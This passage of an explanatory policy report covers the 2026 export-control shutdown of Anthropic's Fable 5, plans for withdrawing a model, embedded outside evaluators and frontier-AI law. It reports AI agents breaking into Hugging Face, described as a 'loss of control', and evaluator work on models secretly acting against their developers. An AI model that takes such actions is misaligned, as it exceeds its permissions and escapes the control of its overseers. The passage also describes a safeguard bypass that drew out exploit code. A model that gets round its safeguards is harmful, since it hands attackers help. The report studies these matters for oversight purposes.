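The government has published little of its reasoning. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said other departments had not reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to. Unnamed officials gave a fuller account in The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*. They said the National Security Agency had seen Amazon's findings, and that they had first urged Anthropic to withdraw the model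 voluntarily. They said Amodei asked for more time and information.

In February, before the order, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by describing its models as dangerous. Neither view is evidence of whether the bypass was serious.

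The legal basis was contested too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "novel and uncertain", because a person who uses a model over the internet never receives the model itself.

### Was the same help available elsewhere?

Anthropic objected that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company ran the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report added almost no risk.

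This is the right comparison to make, but Anthropic ran it on its own product during a dispute with its regulator. Its account of the finding also changed. On 12 June it described a few minor, already known flaws, and it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. It called the whole episode routine defensive work, but later listed exploit development among the high-risk uses it expects Fable 5's safeguards to block. The safeguard had therefore failed to stop something it was meant to block, even if the failure did little damage.

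The order would be justified on safety grounds only if the method worked on tasks that other models can't do. Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities. The government has not published evidence to the contrary, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew something more or misread a weak finding.

Anthropic also warned that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. That is true if any bypass justifies a recall, since every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses. But the government never stated its standard. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked for it in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had requested a voluntary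 pause, who could restore access, and by what criteria.

### The terms of return

On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said the few answers that still got through weren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the suspension seems to have achieved only a repair that Anthropic might have made with the model online.

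In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments, as he describes them, includes a number or a deadline, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic has kept them.

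### A withdrawal plan

Anthropic showed that a company can switch off a major model within hours. The episode also showed what a developer should settle in advance.

A named person with the authority to withdraw a function or a whole model, without asking the product team, should be on duty at all hours. The chief executive can review the decision afterwards. Restoring access should need a second signature from someone who didn't build the repair, because restoring it too early can do more harm than keeping it offline a day longer than necessary. The withdrawal plan should also name the person who receives government orders and checks what they require.

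The developer needs several switches for cutting off access, because with only one it must either do nothing or cut everyone off.

| Finding | Response | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bypass that gives no more help than other available models | Repair it with the model online | Days |
| A bypass that gives real help with one kind of attack | Close that function, or limit it to vetted users | One hour |
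| A bypass that works for many dangerous tasks, or a confirmed case of severe misuse | Withdraw the model from general use | One hour |
| Signs that vetted users' logins are in the wrong hands | Suspend those accounts and replace the keys | Minutes |

These times are suggestions, and a developer should rehearse meeting them. In their simulation, Clymer and colleagues allowed a month to correct a failed safeguard, but they assumed slow attacks by novices, whereas a capable model can help someone break into a company in an afternoon.

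Better sorting of users would have made the Fable 5 shutdown smaller. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from other customers. US security teams also lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, although the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards. The withdrawal plan has to cover every route to the model, including cloud companies that resell it. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

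When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it moved new sessions in its own products to the customer's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reported that open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error and that software calling Fable 5 directly stopped working. A customer that runs a hospital's scheduling system on a model can't rewrite it in one evening. Developers should name a replacement in advance, let customers test their software on it, and let them choose whether to switch automatically or stop. Some will prefer to stop, because a weaker model might make mistakes that nobody notices.

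Before a developer reopens a withdrawn model, it should do more than block the reported prompts, since a persistent attacker can still get past a filter that stops 99% of attempts. People who haven't seen the repair should attack it with their own variations, including on tasks that weaker models can't do. Investigators should also search the stored conversations for anyone who used the bypass before the developer knew about it. If they find someone, the developer may need to warn the likely targets before reopening the model, because repairing the filter won't undo the help that person received.

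## Outside testers and legal duties

A developer that repairs its own safeguards, tests the repair and decides when to reopen the model is checking its own work. Outside testers can also check it, and laws can require the developer to disclose its results. But as of December 2026, almost nobody outside a company can prevent it from releasing a model.

### What outsiders add, and what limits them

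People who test a model for their employer may own shares in the company or hope for promotion there. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) therefore requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

Governments also know things that companies don't. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Government specialists can write test questions about secrets that a company's staff don't know, and can warn the developer that an answer is dangerous without explaining why.

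An outsider can also run the same test on several companies' models, as the UK AI Security Institute does with its simulated networks. A tester with no product to sell has no reason to pick comparisons that make a model look good, which thezvi suspected Google of doing with Argon.

Outside researchers rarely get enough time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

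Outside testers may also get access too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the AI evaluation lab Apollo Research points out that, until recently, outsiders often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Apollo argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

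Outside testers also need the developer's permission. The company usually decides who tests, what they see and whether they are invited back, so a tester who wants to return has a reason to soften criticism.

### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. Its counterpart, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and stayed within NIST. The Commerce Department told CAISI to make voluntary testing agreements with companies, lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign models.

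Both have found flaws that a developer had missed. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An intruder could combine them with another attack to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI was proud of this cooperation, so its account probably leaves out any tests that went badly.

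Neither institute can demand a model or forbid a release. The US government used export controls to force Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, and the order came from a different part of the Commerce Department.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. The arrangements that followed vary considerably.

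| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | The company's models and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access; can publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
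| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

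Only SecureBio's assignment is specifically about misuse. OpenAI's four assessors focus on models that act against their developer's wishes, so even excellent reports from them would provide little evidence about whether the biology filters work. Anyone who cites these programmes as evidence of good misuse testing should say which evaluator looked at misuse, and when.

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to the promise. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction. But they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. The lack of customer data is a serious gap for misuse testing, because evaluators can't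 check a sample of conversations for abuse that the monitoring missed. Anthropic could supply a sample with personal details removed.

Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Staff messages could show whether anyone had objected to a release, which a finished safety document might leave out.

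Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI had fired him by then, so he had both direct knowledge and a grievance. The company replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

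The rules on publication matter as much as access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the thezvi blog, quotes terms that bar Apollo's team from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee says that managers cut a test short, the report may therefore never mention it. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay is sensible for a working jailbreak but harder to justify for a finding that the company launched too early, since no repair depends on keeping that finding secret.

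As a useful safeguard, Transluce has agreed to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also send an unredacted version of the report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The refusals are worth reading first, because a favourable conclusion deserves much less confidence if Transluce asked for the results of failed tests and didn't get them.

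Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI undertook it voluntarily. But because it is voluntary, OpenAI can also narrow or end it. Even if outside testers had full access, the company would still decide whether to release the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

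### What the law requires at each stage

The EU's AI Act and the American state laws on frontier models deal mainly with severe harm. Everyday abuse comes under other rules, such as the EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

**During training.** The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that amount or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice schedules this work, with lighter evaluations at trigger points that the developer sets in advance, such as amounts of computing or stages of development.

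Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes furthest on internal deployment. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a nonpublic summary of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months.

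A signatory of the Code must complete a full risk assessment and send a report to the Commission's AI Office by the time its model enters the EU market. In limited cases, a company that has already sent an interim report may send the full one up to 15 business days later. The Code also expects independent outside evaluators to take part, with some exceptions. California requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a model or earlier. Large developers must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to use any.

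After release, EU signatories must update their reports when the risk changes materially, and must check their most capable models at least every six months. In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Misuse mostly counts as a critical safety incident only if it has already caused harm, so developers need not report a jailbreak that someone found but never used for an attack.

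New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois passed a third law, SB 315, in early 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups all three laws as transparency legislation, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report incidents.

| Duty | Stage | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
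| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU: notify the Commission of a model above the threshold | Training | AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU: evaluate at trigger points | Development and use | AI Office | The same |
| EU: full assessment and report | By market entry | AI Office, usually with evidence from outside evaluators | The same |
| EU: update the report, report serious incidents | After release | AI Office | The same |
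| California: publish a safety framework and follow it | All stages, with a yearly review | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| California: summarise risks from internal use | Internal deployment | Office of Emergency Services | The same |
| California: publish a transparency report | Release | Attorney general | The same |
| California: report critical incidents | Mostly after release | Office of Emergency Services | The same |
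| New York, from January 2027: publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | All stages | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord: work with outside auditors or evaluators | Not fixed | Evaluators the company chooses | None |

The penalties in California and the EU differ greatly. In the earlier break-even example, a six-week delay cost a developer $120 million, so one $1 million fine in California is less than 1% of the cost of waiting. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million, which could change the decision about whether to wait.

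The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and has no legal force, but it has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its embedded assessments to the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not link them to Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

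### Which laws can stop a model

None of these laws requires a developer to get a government's permission before releasing a model, though the EU's comes closest. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company that refuses. But the AI Office may receive the developer's report on launch day, so its officials could begin reading it when customers are already using the model. A recall at that point would achieve very little if the model's weights are open.

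The state laws rely on disclosure and on penalties afterwards. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit like this may make companies more careful with later models, though it came four months after the attack.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights. If the company plans to sell the model later, the Code's evaluations during development still catch some problems early. California's law covers internal use directly, but the state receives a summary of the company's findings and can't order the company to withdraw staff access.

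### How OpenAI turns the duties into procedure

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European rules in one document. It defines a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the one for severe harm in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, so the Frontier Governance Framework also covers disasters too small to meet the voluntary threshold.

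The procedure starts with threat models for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Staff test the model before deployment and place it in one of three risk tiers. The upper two tiers closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. Staff then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and record their reasons, along with the conditions under which those reasons might stop holding. These conditions serve the same purpose as the expiry conditions in a decision record.

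OpenAI assigns legal responsibility for compliance to OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and to OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, where the Irish company's board oversees systemic risk. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes any material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The framework's weakest commitments are the optional ones. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for help and "may from time to time" run light tests after a model changes. The framework applies its process to internally deployed models only "in some cases", and only for risks that result from circumventing oversight. This seems narrower than California's law, which mentions such risks as one example of danger from internal use. The framework would not cover an employee who deliberately uses an unfiltered model to plan an attack.

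The six-monthly check has exceptions too. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The first exception doesn't account for risk that grows while the model stays the same. A separate rule requires an update when there are reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, but it works only if staff are looking for such grounds.

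Companies have a reason to write this way. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so firm promises carry a legal risk that "may" avoids. thezvi makes a related complaint about Anthropic, which wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He describes this as one submission for the law and another "for real". An outsider should read both of a company's documents and ask which one its staff follow when the two conflict.

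### The dispute over mandatory approval

Amodei writes that Anthropic favoured transparency in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, and detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks Mythos changed that by showing what a model could do to software security. In June 2026 he called for a system like the one the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify aircraft.

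Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government could block a release or reverse it. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

In his November essay, Amodei also asked for compulsory embedded evaluators. He opposes letting a federal law override stricter state laws, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have followed every rule. A careless developer could then still be liable to people harmed by a danger that its required tests missed.

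Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested international oversight in an October 2023 interview with the Guardian. He would start with a scientific panel like the one on climate change and eventually create something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. An international inspector could compare developers across borders, but governments would first have to agree to let it in. His suggestion was also much less specific about who could block a release.

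The Trump administration has moved back and forth. By early June it had issued an executive order on AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step but wanted it to require testing. Days later the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline, and in September the White House chose a voluntary accord. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes Trump as strongly opposed to any binding regulation of AI. An administration can evidently oppose a general rule and still stop a particular model, which may be worse for a developer than a law, because a law would at least state the standard.

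Amodei's November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Some critics think the proposals go too far, and others think they don't go far enough. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

**Capture.** A regulator can end up serving the companies it regulates. Similarly, a developer that picks and pays its own tester will be tempted to pick a lenient one. Anthropic proposes a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This would help, but the few organisations able to test frontier models may still hire from the companies they test and depend on them for information.

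Companies can also shape the law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for a federal system gave much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. If Congress passed such a plan as written, states would lose their powers before the federal testers existed. Government officials can abuse an approval system too, so Amodei wants the power to block limited to the four risks and protected against political favouritism.

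Outside testing can cause delays. Suppose an agency has five teams and each evaluation takes four weeks. It can finish 65 evaluations a year. If developers submit 80 models, the backlog after a year is 15, and the next model waits about 12 weeks for its evaluation to start. The agency could send small updates through a quicker check or hire more teams, but to hire it would have to compete with AI companies for the same specialists.

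The main difficulty is the standard of proof, and faster testing wouldn't remove it. A regulator could block nearly every strong model if developers must prove their models safe, because tests often can't rule out danger, but it will seldom block anything if it must prove a model dangerous. A law could avoid part of this problem by blocking a release when the developer has skipped a required test or missed a safeguard standard set in advance. Officials would then have to judge less, though thezvi's objection about companies that follow rules only on paper would still apply.

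**Small developers.** Thresholds based on computing power and revenue can spare most small companies the fixed cost of compliance. In California, for example, developers below the revenue limit face fewer duties. But the danger depends on what the model can do, and a small company that retrains a powerful open-weight model for hacking might stay below both thresholds. A regulator could use computing power to decide which models must take a cheap screening test, and require the full evaluation only for those that score high.

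Congress has not settled these questions. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By November, Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

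Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks that, at today's level of concern, supporters might have to weaken the rules so much that they would be of little use. He sees better chances for narrower measures such as compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
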